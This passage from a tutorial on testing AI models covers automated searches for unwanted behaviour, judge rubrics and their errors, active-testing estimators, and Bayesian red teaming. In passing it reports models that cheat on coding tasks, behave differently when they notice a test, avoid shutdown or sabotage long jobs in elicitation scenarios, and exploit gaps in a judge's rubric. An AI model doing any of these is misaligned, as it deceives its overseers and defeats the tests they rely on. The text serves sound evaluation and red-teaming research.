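A searcher can propose descriptions of kinds of message, such as "someone in debt asks for reassurance about a risky plan", instead of individual messages. Each description covers many messages, so a search over descriptions (explained in a later section) can find general patterns in fewer steps, but it will tend to miss behaviour that depends on exact wording. The tester also needs to try several messages per description. If 2% of the messages that fit a description trigger the behaviour, a sample of five will miss it about 90% of the time.

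For models that use tools and act over many steps, the input can be a whole task. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that writes scenarios to bring out a named behaviour. Each scenario specifies the situation, the simulated user, and the target's system prompt and environment. Another model then simulates the user and the results of any tools the target calls. This can reveal behaviour that no single message could, such as sabotage during a long job or attempts to avoid being shut down.

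But each test costs more, and its result depends partly on which model runs the scenario. In one of Gupta and colleagues' comparisons, the tester had instructed the target to become steadily more peppy. When GPT-5 ran the scenarios, the target's average score for this trait was only 1 point higher than an uninstructed model's, compared with about 6 points higher when other models ran them.

Simulated tasks can also look artificial, and a target that notices it's being tested may behave differently. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it was to tell simulated coding tasks from real ones. Giving the simulator real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised its realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which targets cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly. This is some reassurance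 about the less realistic tests, at least for this behaviour.

### Yes/no and graded scores

A yes/no score like WeirdChat's is easy to check against a person's label, and averaging it gives a rate. But it gives a searcher no guidance before the first hit. Schwettmann's team at Transluce met this problem when training searchers by reinforcement learning. They solved it with a smoother score, a lower bound on the target's propensity to show the behaviour, calculated using samples from a second model.

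A judge can also grade responses directly. Bloom's judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and a score of 7 or more counts as a hit. The average score and the hit rate can rank inputs differently. If one scenario always scores 6, and another scores 10 half the time and 1 the rest, their averages are 6 and 5.5. A searcher that maximises the average would choose the first, even though its hit rate is 0% and the second's is 50%.

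Graded scores are also least reliable in the middle of the scale, where a searcher most needs them to progress from, say, a 4 to a 7. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, but agreed with people most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale. Even accurate scores may not guide a search to the severe form of a behaviour, because a mild version isn't always a step towards it. For example, prompts that produce increasingly gloomy sympathy may never produce encouragement of self-harm.

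The tester also has to decide how many responses an input gets. An input could count as successful if its only response is a hit, or if any of several hundred is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which the attack Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and another attack, GCG, on 31%. The comparison scored Generation Exploitation on the best of 392 responses to each request, and GCG on a single response. An input with a 1% elicitation probability will produce at least one hit in 392 responses 98% of the time, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

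### How search exploits gaps in a rubric

An early version of WeirdChat's judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. This mistake might hardly matter in a random sample, because few replies mention ice, but it can dominate the results of a search. Once the judge marks one such reply as harmful, the searcher has a reason to write more prompts that lead to advice about ice. The target will probably give that advice, since its training discourages real encouragement of self-harm but not tips about ice. Chowdhury and colleagues found that searches often exploited mistakes like this, especially when the real behaviour was difficult to elicit.

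*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where a model learns to please a judge. It writes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the judge's error that depends on features of the response, such as its length or confident tone. The ice mistake is an example. Noise is random, so averaging several judgements of the same response reduces it. Averaging does not remove bias, because a biased judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. Optimisation can also keep increasing the bias.

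Odd inputs can also cause judge errors. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks which append nonsense text to a request may cause the target to ramble, and that common judges sometimes wrongly score rambling as compliance. A searcher that can use arbitrary strings has more opportunities to find such errors than one restricted to ordinary messages.

The WeirdChat team repaired its rubrics in rounds. In each round, the team ran a search against a draft rubric, and a person read transcripts from the search and labelled whether each actually showed the behaviour. Where the judge's labels differed from the person's, a language model revised the rubric to match the person's. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels consistently matched. Because the transcripts came from the search, the labelling focused on gaps in the rubric that the search was exploiting, some of which random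 conversations would probably never have revealed.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar repair to judges of agent tasks. It revises the rubric but not the judge model, using a small set of runs whose true outcomes are known. People can read the revised rubric and object to it, which is one advantage over retraining the judge.

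This kind of repair has two weaknesses. People who read only the transcripts the judge flagged will catch its false alarms but not the cases it missed. Also, a rubric revised until it fits one set of labels may fit that set better than the next one, so the tester needs fresh labels to measure the final judge's accuracy.

A program can sometimes do part of the judging. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first counts the violations that mechanical checks can verify, then uses a model to judge only the remaining runs. The verified count is a lower bound on the number of violations, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For a behaviour such as replying in the wrong language, a language detector could do most of the judging.

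### The arithmetic of judge errors

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false hits when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 responses, and the judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other responses. A million random responses will contain about 100 real cases, and the judge will catch about 90 of them. It will also flag about 1,000 of the other 999,900 responses, so only about 8% of its 1,090 or so hits will be real.

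The general formula is

real hits / false hits = [p / (1 − p)] × (r / f)

where p is the rate of the behaviour among the responses tested, r is the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f is the share of innocent responses that it flags. A search changes p by choosing inputs that trigger the behaviour more often. It can also change f by choosing inputs that confuse the judge. The table shows some possible results, with r fixed at 90%.

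| What the search does | p | f | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at random | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 8% |
| Finds inputs that trigger the behaviour | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Finds inputs that trigger it and also confuse the judge | 1 in 100 | 5% | 15% |
| Finds only inputs that confuse the judge | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% |

A search that works as intended largely solves the base-rate problem, but about eleven of every twelve early hits are false, and the searcher can't tell which. If the false hits come from random noise, similar inputs will score no better than average and the searcher will move on. If they come from a gap in the rubric, similar inputs will keep scoring high, and the search will end up in the bottom row of the table. It's therefore worth having a person check the first few hits before the searcher builds on them.

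False alarms matter much more than misses when a tester measures a rare behaviour by random sampling. In the example, missing 10% of real cases lowers the measured rate by a tenth, while the false alarms make it about eleven times too high. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, adjust their judges at Pinterest to minimise false alarms while keeping the share of real cases caught above a set level. They report that most of their false alarms are borderline material, not harmless posts. Testers can't assume the same of false alarms found by a search, as the ice example showed.

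If the tester knows both error rates, a standard correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the true rate from the measured rate m:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

In the example m is 0.109%, and the formula correctly gives 0.01%. But when f is close to m, a small error in f changes the result a lot. Estimating f as 0.09% instead of 0.1% would give 0.021%, about double the true rate, and estimating it as 0.11% would give a negative number. Dobi and colleagues also warn that the error rates have to come from the same kind of material as the measurement, so a judge's accuracy on random chats is weak evidence of its accuracy on the output of a search.

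For random samples, the tester can instead run the judge on 100,000 responses and have people read only the hundred or so that it flags, to count how many actually show the behaviour.

A judge's misses become more serious in a search, because the searcher gets no credit for finding a form of the behaviour that the judge overlooks. The searcher then looks elsewhere, and the whole form may stay hidden. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing on one dataset. No formula can correct a measured rate of zero, because there is nothing to scale up, so the tester needs independent labels from people.

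Comparing models is also difficult because a judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each misbehave in 50% of responses and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge reports rates of 60% and 46% because it raises more false alarms on one model and misses more misbehaviour on the other. This matters for WeirdChat, whose judge, Gemma 4 31B, is also one of the six models under test. If Gemma doesn't classify a certain kind of reply as misbehaviour, it might both produce such replies and fail to flag them. Human labels reduce this risk but may not remove it, so a low count for Gemma would be weak evidence that it behaves better than the others.

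### From hits to a catalogue

A successful search finds many versions of the same behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into 1,300 patterns, with an average of about 135 transcripts each. The number of patterns depends on how similar prompts must be to be grouped together, so it is more a measure of the catalogue's size than a count of distinct faults in the models.

The team then sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern produces its behaviour. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly every response. New samples are necessary because the search selected prompts that had produced a hit, and some will have done so by luck. Low rates take many samples to measure precisely. Even a thousand responses to a prompt with a 1% elicitation probability will usually include anywhere from 4 to 16 hits. Resampling doesn't correct the judge's errors. If a prompt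 reliably leads to advice about ice and a faulty rubric counts that advice as encouraging self-harm, the measured rate will be high no matter how many responses are sampled. Like a search's hit rate, these rates don't show how often users will encounter the behaviour.

### Behaviour that nobody named in advance

Every step so far assumes that the tester can describe the behaviour beforehand, so it is easy to miss one that nobody has thought of. For example, no evaluation had flagged the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that its use had risen by 175% since the model's launch. Once someone had thought of goblins, measuring the behaviour took little more than a word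 count. *BLOOM-WILT* later included "goblin fixation" among its test behaviours, with a one-sentence definition.

Testers can leave room for surprises by making the definition broader. Anthropic's *Petri* starts from written instructions about what to investigate, talks with the target and scores each conversation on several safety-related dimensions. It then passes the most worrying transcripts to people. Its first trial covered 14 models with 111 sets of instructions. WeirdChat began with broad types of trouble, and at the end a language model ranked the entries by how surprising or dangerous they were. This ranking helps readers find the strangest entries, but it can't bring back anything the rubrics had already rejected.

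Another option is to search for a sign that something went wrong, without specifying what. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then determine whether the model was responsible. One user had lost data after running code that deleted whole rows of a spreadsheet. Another had waited hours for work that the model said it would do in the background but couldn't. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. This helps direct attention, but a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 would rise to only about 1 in 5,000 among the selected conversations. The method also needs real users and will tend to miss failures they enjoy, such as flattery.

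Broad definitions make judging harder. A judge asked whether a reply is "concerning" has more room for error than one asked whether it recommends self-harm, and a searcher has more room to exploit those errors. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend exploring with Petri first, then using Bloom to measure how widespread a behaviour is once it has been named. Exploration still depends on what the test writer can think of. *BLOOM-WILT* acknowledges that scenarios its auditor can't think of will go untested. For example, a model asked to invent worrying situations might never have thought to count mentions of goblins.

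## Choosing which items of an existing pool to test

Sometimes a tester has more inputs than they can check. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of clinical questionnaires that help decide whether a patient's treatment will be covered. A model can easily answer thousands of them, but marking the answers takes a clinician's time. If the pool has 10,000 items and clinicians can provide only 300 labels (expert verdicts on responses), the tester has to choose which 300 responses they will read.

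Active testing means choosing which items to label so that the labels give an accurate estimate of an average over the whole pool, such as the model's accuracy or the share of responses that show a behaviour. Labelling 300 random items gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that it would be right on average if the tester repeated this many times. But any single estimate could be well off, and active testing is meant to reduce that variation without introducing bias.

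### Why hard-looking items give the wrong average

Suppose 90% of the items in a pool are easy and the model fails on 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it fails on 40%. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. A tester who takes half the sample from each group and averages the results will get about 20.5%, and one who tests only hard items will get about 40%.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that choosing the items a model seems least sure about has the same effect, because those items tend to be harder than average. People who choose training data this way can often ignore the bias and, unlike testers, can even benefit from it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) found in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the bias can help a neural network, because it partly cancels the effect of overfitting.

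The tester can correct for this by giving less weight to the kinds of item that the sample over-represents. With two groups, the tester can simply work out the failure rate in each, then combine the rates, weighting each by its group's share of the pool. This gives 4.9% on average no matter how the tester splits the labels between the groups.

### The LURE estimator

Many methods give every item its own chance of selection, so each result needs its own weight. Farquhar and colleagues devised the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) to supply these weights, and Kossen and colleagues applied it to testing. The estimate is

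R = (1/M) × Σ v_m × L_m

with weights

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1]

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels, and m is an item's place in the order of selection. L_m is the item's loss, which measures how badly the model did on it. For a yes/no behaviour, the loss is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, so the average loss over the pool is the hit rate.

The weight depends on q_m, the probability with which the method chose the item at step m from those still unlabelled. There are N − m + 1 of these, so random sampling would choose each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). Dividing this by q_m gives 1/((N − m + 1) × q_m), which equals 1 if the method was as likely as random sampling to choose the item, 1/5 if it was five times as likely, and 10 if it was a tenth as likely. With 300 labels from a pool of 10,000, the first item chosen would have a weight of 1,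 0.22 or 9.7 in these three cases.

These weights differ slightly from the fractions because the factor (N − M)/(N − m) corrects for never labelling an item twice. The fraction alone would estimate the average loss of the items remaining at each step, which is too low if the method has already removed many of the hard ones. The factor compensates by pulling the weights towards 1, most strongly for the earliest selections. When the tester labels the whole pool, the factor is 0 for every item before the last, and all the weights equal 1.

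LURE is unbiased only if every unlabelled item has some chance of selection at every step, because weighting can't correct for an item that the method would never choose. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring item fails this condition. The tester can fix this by choosing at random some of the time or by giving every unlabelled item a minimum probability of selection. A later section uses similar weights for rare responses instead of inputs.

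### What makes a good choice of probabilities

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the ideal is to choose each item with probability proportional to its loss. An item with twice the loss then gets half the weight, so any single label gives the pool's average loss exactly. Choosing items this way requires knowing all the losses in advance, which would make testing unnecessary.

Kossen and colleagues therefore use a surrogate that predicts the correct label for each item, and choose items in proportion to the target's expected loss, calculated from the surrogate's predictions. The surrogate doesn't have to be more accurate than the target, but it helps if it makes different mistakes. When they used an image classifier's own uncertainty to choose clothing pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. The classifier was sometimes confidently wrong,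 and its own uncertainty could not reveal those errors. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate they tried on that task. In larger tests on three image datasets, with groups of networks as surrogates, active testing needed roughly a quarter to a half as many labels as random sampling.

### Dividing labels between groups

A simpler approach is to sort the pool into groups, called strata, and sample at random within each. The tester still has to decide how many labels each stratum gets, and the standard rule is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes it, each stratum gets labels in proportion to N_h × S_h, where N_h is its size and S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a yes/no outcome with failure rate p_h, S_h is √(p_h × (1 − p_h)).

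In the example, the easy group has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995 and the hard group √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.490. Multiplying these by the groups' shares of the pool gives 0.0895 and 0.0490, so the hard group should get 0.0490/0.1385, or about 35% of the labels. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is 0.1385²/n = 0.0192/n. Random sampling from the whole pool gives a variance of 0.049 × 0.951/n = 0.0466/n, so it needs about 2.4 times as many labels to be equally precise.

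The same arithmetic gives the cost of other splits, assuming the pool is much larger than the sample:

| How the tester divides the labels | Share to the hard group | Labels needed to match 1,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the groups | about 10% | 1,000 |
| By group size | 10% | 706 |
| Neyman allocation | 35% | 412 |
| Equally | 50% | 447 |
| By expected number of failures | 82% | 1,000 |
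| Almost entirely to the hard group | 95% | about 3,500 |

Fixing the hard group's share of the labels at 10%, instead of leaving it to chance, is enough on its own to reduce the number of labels needed by almost 30%. About 82% of the failures are in the hard group, but sending 82% of the labels there is no better than random sampling. The easy group makes up nine-tenths of the pool, so even a small error in its estimated failure rate matters to the overall estimate. A search that tries to find as many failures as possible would therefore be a poor way to measure how common they are.

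The ideal of choosing items in proportion to their loss assumes that the tester knows exactly which items will fail. Here the tester knows only that a hard item has a 40% chance of failing. The best split has to allow for that uncertainty, so it can differ from the ideal.

Testers also rarely know the standard deviations in advance. *TS-Neyman* starts with uncertain estimates and updates them as labels arrive, while continuing to sample strata whose variation is still unclear. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) similarly gives a bonus to strata that have few labels, much like the UCB rule in the meeting study. It forms the strata by grouping prompts that produce similar activations inside the target, so it needs white-box access. It gave the most accurate estimates in 26 of 32 comparisons with five other selection methods, though none of the five was plain random sampling.

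### Cheap surrogates for language models

Kossen and colleagues usually recommend retraining the surrogate as new labels arrive, which takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that retraining wasn't necessary. They made a surrogate by putting 50 labelled examples in a language model's prompt, a technique called in-context learning, and never updated it. The targets were the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the tasks were to classify film reviews, financial news, possible hate speech, and sentences as subjective or objective.

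The chance of choosing an item x was proportional to

a(x) = −Σ_y π(y | x) × log f(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the surrogate's probability for label y and f(y | x) is the target's. This is the loss that the surrogate expects the target to have. Suppose the surrogate gives a 90% probability that a review is positive. If the target agrees, a(x) is 0.33. If the target gives only 10%, a(x) is 2.08, so the method is about six times as likely to choose that review.

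The median reduction in squared error, compared with random sampling, was 32% across budgets of up to 400 labels. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is like needing about a third fewer labels for the same error. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked for most tests of the 70-billion-parameter target. Choosing the items that the surrogate was unsure about gave good results even without running the target on the whole pool, which helps when the target's responses take a lot of compute.

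When the larger model was used as its own surrogate on film reviews, the squared error with 400 labels was 3.4 times that of random sampling. The cause was incorrect labels in the dataset. Of the 45 items on which the target had the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled. The method rarely chooses items that the target and surrogate both confidently get right, so when it does choose one and the label is wrong, a large loss gets a large weight. Removing the high-loss items solved the problem. A judge that occasionally makes confident mistakes could distort an estimate in the same way.

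A weak surrogate can also make active testing worse than random sampling. On MMLU, a harder multiple-choice exam, the smaller Llama model got only 42% of questions right. Using this model as the surrogate for the larger one gave a squared error 30% higher than random sampling at 400 labels. Berrada and colleagues call this a graceful failure, which is a fair description compared with the result on film reviews.

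*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) offers an alternative to LURE that uses the surrogate for the estimate as well as the selection, averaging the surrogate's expected loss over every item in the pool. Berrada and colleagues found this method less accurate than LURE in most cases with the fixed surrogates, because the surrogate's errors directly affect the estimate. The next section covers ProEval and other methods built around a statistical model of failure.

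### Estimating the error from a single run

Researchers can measure a method's error by running it hundreds of times on a fully labelled dataset, but in practice a tester runs it once, without knowing the true answer. Berrada and colleagues suggest estimating the error with a bootstrap that reuses the labels from that one run. The tester takes the weighted losses v_m × L_m, draws a new sample of the same size from them with replacement, and calculates its average. After 1,000 repetitions, the variance of these averages is an estimate of the squared error.

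The method has no theoretical guarantee, because the bootstrap treats selections as independent when each can depend on earlier ones. In the experiments, intervals meant to contain the true squared error 95% of the time did so 88% of the time, and about 94% in most runs with at least 100 labels. Resampling also can't show the effect of items the run never chose. If the pool contains a few failures with very low selection probabilities, the estimate from a run that misses them all will look more precise than it is.

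The bootstrap also measures only variation, so it relies on the estimate being unbiased. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, show how a bias can go unnoticed. They used active testing to estimate the accuracy of text classifiers on a set of newsgroup posts. The typical error stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 percentage points as the number of labels rose from 10 to 100, because random variation fell while the bias grew. From about 60 labels onwards, the estimates were consistently too high.

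### Free-form answers

Berrada and colleagues tested models that choose one label from a short list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to extend the approach to models that write out their answers, and found that it no longer beat random sampling. They give three reasons:

- **Wording looks like uncertainty.** The obvious extension averages the surrogate's uncertainty over every word it writes. A surrogate that could phrase the same answer in many ways then looks unsure of it.
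- **Models are overconfident.** Their measured uncertainty falls within a narrow range, so it does little to separate easy items from hard ones.
- **The weights magnify mismatches.** If the surrogate is sure about an item and the target isn't, LURE rarely chooses the item but gives it a large weight when it does.

Replacing word-level uncertainty with a measure based on meaning did not help while they kept LURE, which suggests that the third problem was serious on its own. They therefore switched to strata:

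1. A smaller surrogate answers each item ten times.
2. The method groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the groups' shares. Ten matching answers give 0, while a split of five, three and two gives 1.03.
3. Items with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size, ordered by entropy.
4. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to N_h × (√(p_h × (1 − p_h)) + 0.75), where p_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that fall in the largest group.
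5. The tester labels random items within each stratum and weights the strata by size.

The fourth step is a cautious version of Neyman allocation that uses the surrogate's disagreement with itself in place of the unknown standard deviation. The square root is at most 0.5, so adding 0.75 limits the sampling rate of any stratum to 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times that of any other. By contrast, Berrada and colleagues set a minimum probability that allows LURE weights of nearly 10. Smaller differences in weight limit both the damage when the surrogate is wrong and the possible gain.

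Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision (22.9% fewer on average). On the science exam GPQA-Diamond, it needed 22 labels where random sampling needed 30. In one set of tests, it reduced the squared error by 16% on average. Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations would have reduced it by 17%, so the method achieved nearly all of the reduction possible with these strata. A larger reduction would require strata that separate failures from successes more cleanly.

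Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept LURE and changed the task instead. They turned each multiple-choice question into a statement built from the model's second most likely answer, and chose items using the model's uncertainty about whether the statement was true. Their best selection rule lowered the error by about 40% on average over three datasets. However, only two of the nine rules they tried beat random sampling on average, so a tester who had to pick a rule in advance could easily have picked a bad one. Using the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error, and the worst rule increased it almost fiftyfold.

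A program can mark the answers in all these benchmarks, and it is less clear how well the methods would work for a behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Semantic entropy measures how unsure a surrogate is of its answer. If the surrogate reliably avoids the behaviour, its entropy won't show which inputs lead the target to produce it. The estimate would remain unbiased, but the strata might not make it any more precise.

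### A stronger baseline than random sampling

Most of these studies report gains over random sampling, which is easy to beat with an automatic judge. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on datasets that people had already fully labelled. Its baseline sorts items into ten bins by the judge's score and labels the same fraction of each bin. Also using the scores to correct the estimate reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. For 18 of 19 question-answering systems, an active method, RobustASI, beat a version of itself that selects items at random, but it beat the ten-bin baseline for only four.

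Unequal allocation helped more in some datasets and did harm in others. It does harm when the judge gives confident scores to items on which human verdicts vary, because those items then get too few labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found a modest benefit even in a favourable case, where the judge predicted human ratings well for one group of items and badly for another. Varying the sampling rate between the groups saved at most 12.9% of the human reviews.

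A better judge doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies testers who label one prompt at a time until they can tell whether an update has changed a model's accuracy. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a prompt correctly. Neyman allocation will rarely label that prompt, but if it does and the judge is wrong, the result will have a huge weight. The tester has to allow for this possibility throughout, which slows the decision even if no such error appears. Improving the judge from 93.3% to 99.9% accuracy increased the number of labels that Neyman allocation required. The paper's alternative sets a minimum sampling rate for each prompt, based on how far its result could fall below the judge's prediction.

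### What the pool leaves out

Active testing also finds some failures as a by-product. With the Neyman split in the earlier example, about 15% of the labelled responses would be failures, compared with 4.9% in a random sample, so a developer who wants examples to study would get about three times as many for the same number of labels.

But all those examples come from an existing pool, and the precision of the estimate applies only to that pool. Even if the tester labels all 10,000 items and finds no hits, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% for the behaviour's rate in use, and that bound holds only if the pool was a random sample of real inputs. Careful selection can let the tester estimate the pool's average with fewer labels, but it can't provide more information than labelling every item would.

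Choosing tests from an existing pool cannot reveal a behaviour that no item in the pool triggers. If the pool has no question like the one about grout cleaner in WeirdChat, every method in this section could correctly estimate the pool's rate of sexual advances as zero. The tester would need inputs from outside the pool to discover the behaviour.

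## Choosing the next test with a statistical model of failure

The surrogates used in active testing are more useful if they also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The tester can then calculate how much each possible test would help with their goal before running it. The same test can be ideal for one goal and useless for another.

### How much a test can teach

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed judging an experiment by how much it should reduce the experimenter's uncertainty. Lindley meant this for cases where the aim is to learn about the world, not to reach a decision. If θ is what the tester wants to know, x is the input and y is the result, the expected information gain (EIG) is

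EIG(x) = H[θ] − E(H[θ | y, x])

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. E is the average over the results the test might give, weighted by how likely the tester thinks each one is. As *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains, this equals the mutual information between θ and y, so the formula also works the other way round:

EIG(x) = H[y | x] − E(H[y | θ, x])

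The first term is the tester's uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the tester knew θ, because the target samples its responses at random. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the information about θ that the tester can expect to gain from the test.

Suppose the tester wants to know a prompt's elicitation probability and plans to sample one response. The table shows the value of that test for four prompts.

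| What the tester believes about the elicitation probability | Chance of a hit | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Exactly 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Either 0% or 40%, equally likely | 20% | 0.24 bits |
| Either 0% or 100%, equally likely | 50% | 1 bit |

The tester learns nothing from testing the prompt most likely to produce a hit, because its elicitation probability is already known. Testing the prompt with only a 20% chance of a hit is more informative. Two of the prompts have a 50% chance of a hit but only one is worth testing, so the tester can't choose a prompt based only on how uncertain its result is.

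The table counts only what a test reveals about the tested prompt. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that θ can be almost anything, including the highest point of a function or a set of future predictions. If θ is the failure rate of a whole pool of prompts, testing a prompt already known to fail 90% of the time is still useless, but testing one that resembles hundreds of others becomes valuable.

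The calculation is easy with a yes/no judge, because there are only two results to average over. It can take a lot of computation when there are many possible results. A more basic limitation is that every term comes from the tester's model of how inputs lead to results. Rainforth and colleagues say that simple rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

### Different goals, different tests

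Most testers want more than information. Suppose a judge scores responses from 0 to 1, a score of 0.5 or more is a hit, and the surrogate makes these predictions for three untested prompts, each with a standard deviation:

- Prompt A: 0.7 ± 0.1
- Prompt B: 0.5 ± 0.3
- Prompt C: 0.2 ± 0.2

**Finding the worst input.** Bayesian optimisation looks for the input with the highest score in as few tests as possible. A common acquisition function is the expected improvement, E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)], where f(x) is the unknown score and f⁺ is the best score so far. If the best score so far is 0.5, the expected improvement is 0.20 for A and 0.12 for B, so the search tests A. If the best is 0.8, the values fall to 0.008 for A and 0.025 for B, so the search tests B. A is unlikely to beat 0.8 by much, but B's score is uncertain enough that it might.

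**Mapping every input above a threshold.** Level-set estimation is used to classify every input as above or below a threshold. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes a standard method that gives each input a confidence interval and concentrates testing on the inputs it can't yet classify. With a threshold of 0.5 and intervals of one standard deviation, A's interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, so A is provisionally above the threshold. C's runs from 0 to 0.4, so C is provisionally below it. B's runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so only B is unresolved.

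Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, use the term active search for **collecting as many hits as possible**. The chance of a hit, meaning a score above 0.5, is 98% for A, 50% for B and 7% for C, so a searcher with one test left should choose A. With many tests left, B might be better. If B resembles 500 untested prompts and A resembles none, a hit on B would show where to find many more hits.

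Garnett and colleagues proved that planning more tests ahead can beat planning fewer ahead by an arbitrarily large margin. But choosing the best next test requires considering every possible sequence of remaining tests and results. With 10,000 prompts and five tests left, a direct calculation would take around 3 × 10²¹ steps, according to the formula in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018), so practical searches use approximations.

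Garnett and colleagues also define active surveying, which aims to estimate the proportion of inputs that are hits, a goal close to that of active testing. Level-set estimation is usually the best match of the four for a developer who wants to know the whole range of inputs that bring out a behaviour.

### Gaussian processes

All these rules need predictions with uncertainties, and many searches get them from a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, used here to model the function f that gives the target's score on each input. Its prior has a mean μ(x), which is the score the tester expects on x before any tests, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives how strongly the tester expects the scores of x and x′ to vary together.

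A kernel usually works on numbers, so an embedding model first turns each text prompt into a list of numbers, placing prompts with similar meanings close together. The kernel then gives a higher covariance to prompts that are closer together.

After some tests, the updated prediction (the posterior mean) and its variance are

μ_t(x) = μ(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

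where X is the list of tested inputs, y is their scores, and K is the matrix of covariances between them, with the noise variance added along its diagonal. The first formula shifts the prediction for x when related inputs score higher or lower than expected. The second reduces its uncertainty.

Suppose every prompt starts with an expected score of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise variance is 0.01, and the first prompt tested scores 1. A prompt whose correlation with the tested one is 0.8 has a covariance with it of 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072. Its predicted score rises to 0.1 + (0.072/0.10) × 0.9 = 0.75 and its standard deviation falls to 0.20, which makes it a promising candidate. For a prompt with a correlation of only 0.1, the predicted score rises to 0.18 and the standard deviation stays at about 0.30.

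The variance formula doesn't contain the scores y, so if the kernel is fixed, the tester's uncertainty depends on which inputs they have tested but not on their scores. A tester who only wants to reduce uncertainty could therefore choose all the tests in advance. The search becomes adaptive when the tester also uses the predicted scores to choose tests, or refits the kernel as results arrive.

How well this works depends on whether similar text leads to similar behaviour. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested this on prompts that had produced no failures in five responses. It ranked them using embeddings and other features of the text, then compared the ranking with the results of further sampling. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the newly revealed failures for a Qwen model and 18.7% for a Gemma model, compared with 10% expected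 for a random tenth. So the text helps predict hidden failures, but most of them were outside the top tenth.

### Bayesian optimisation for red teaming

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to chatbots. Its method, Bayesian red teaming (BRT), starts with a large pool of user messages and tests some at random. It fits a Gaussian process to the results, tests a batch of messages with high expected improvement, and repeats. A classifier scores how offensive each reply is from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a hit.

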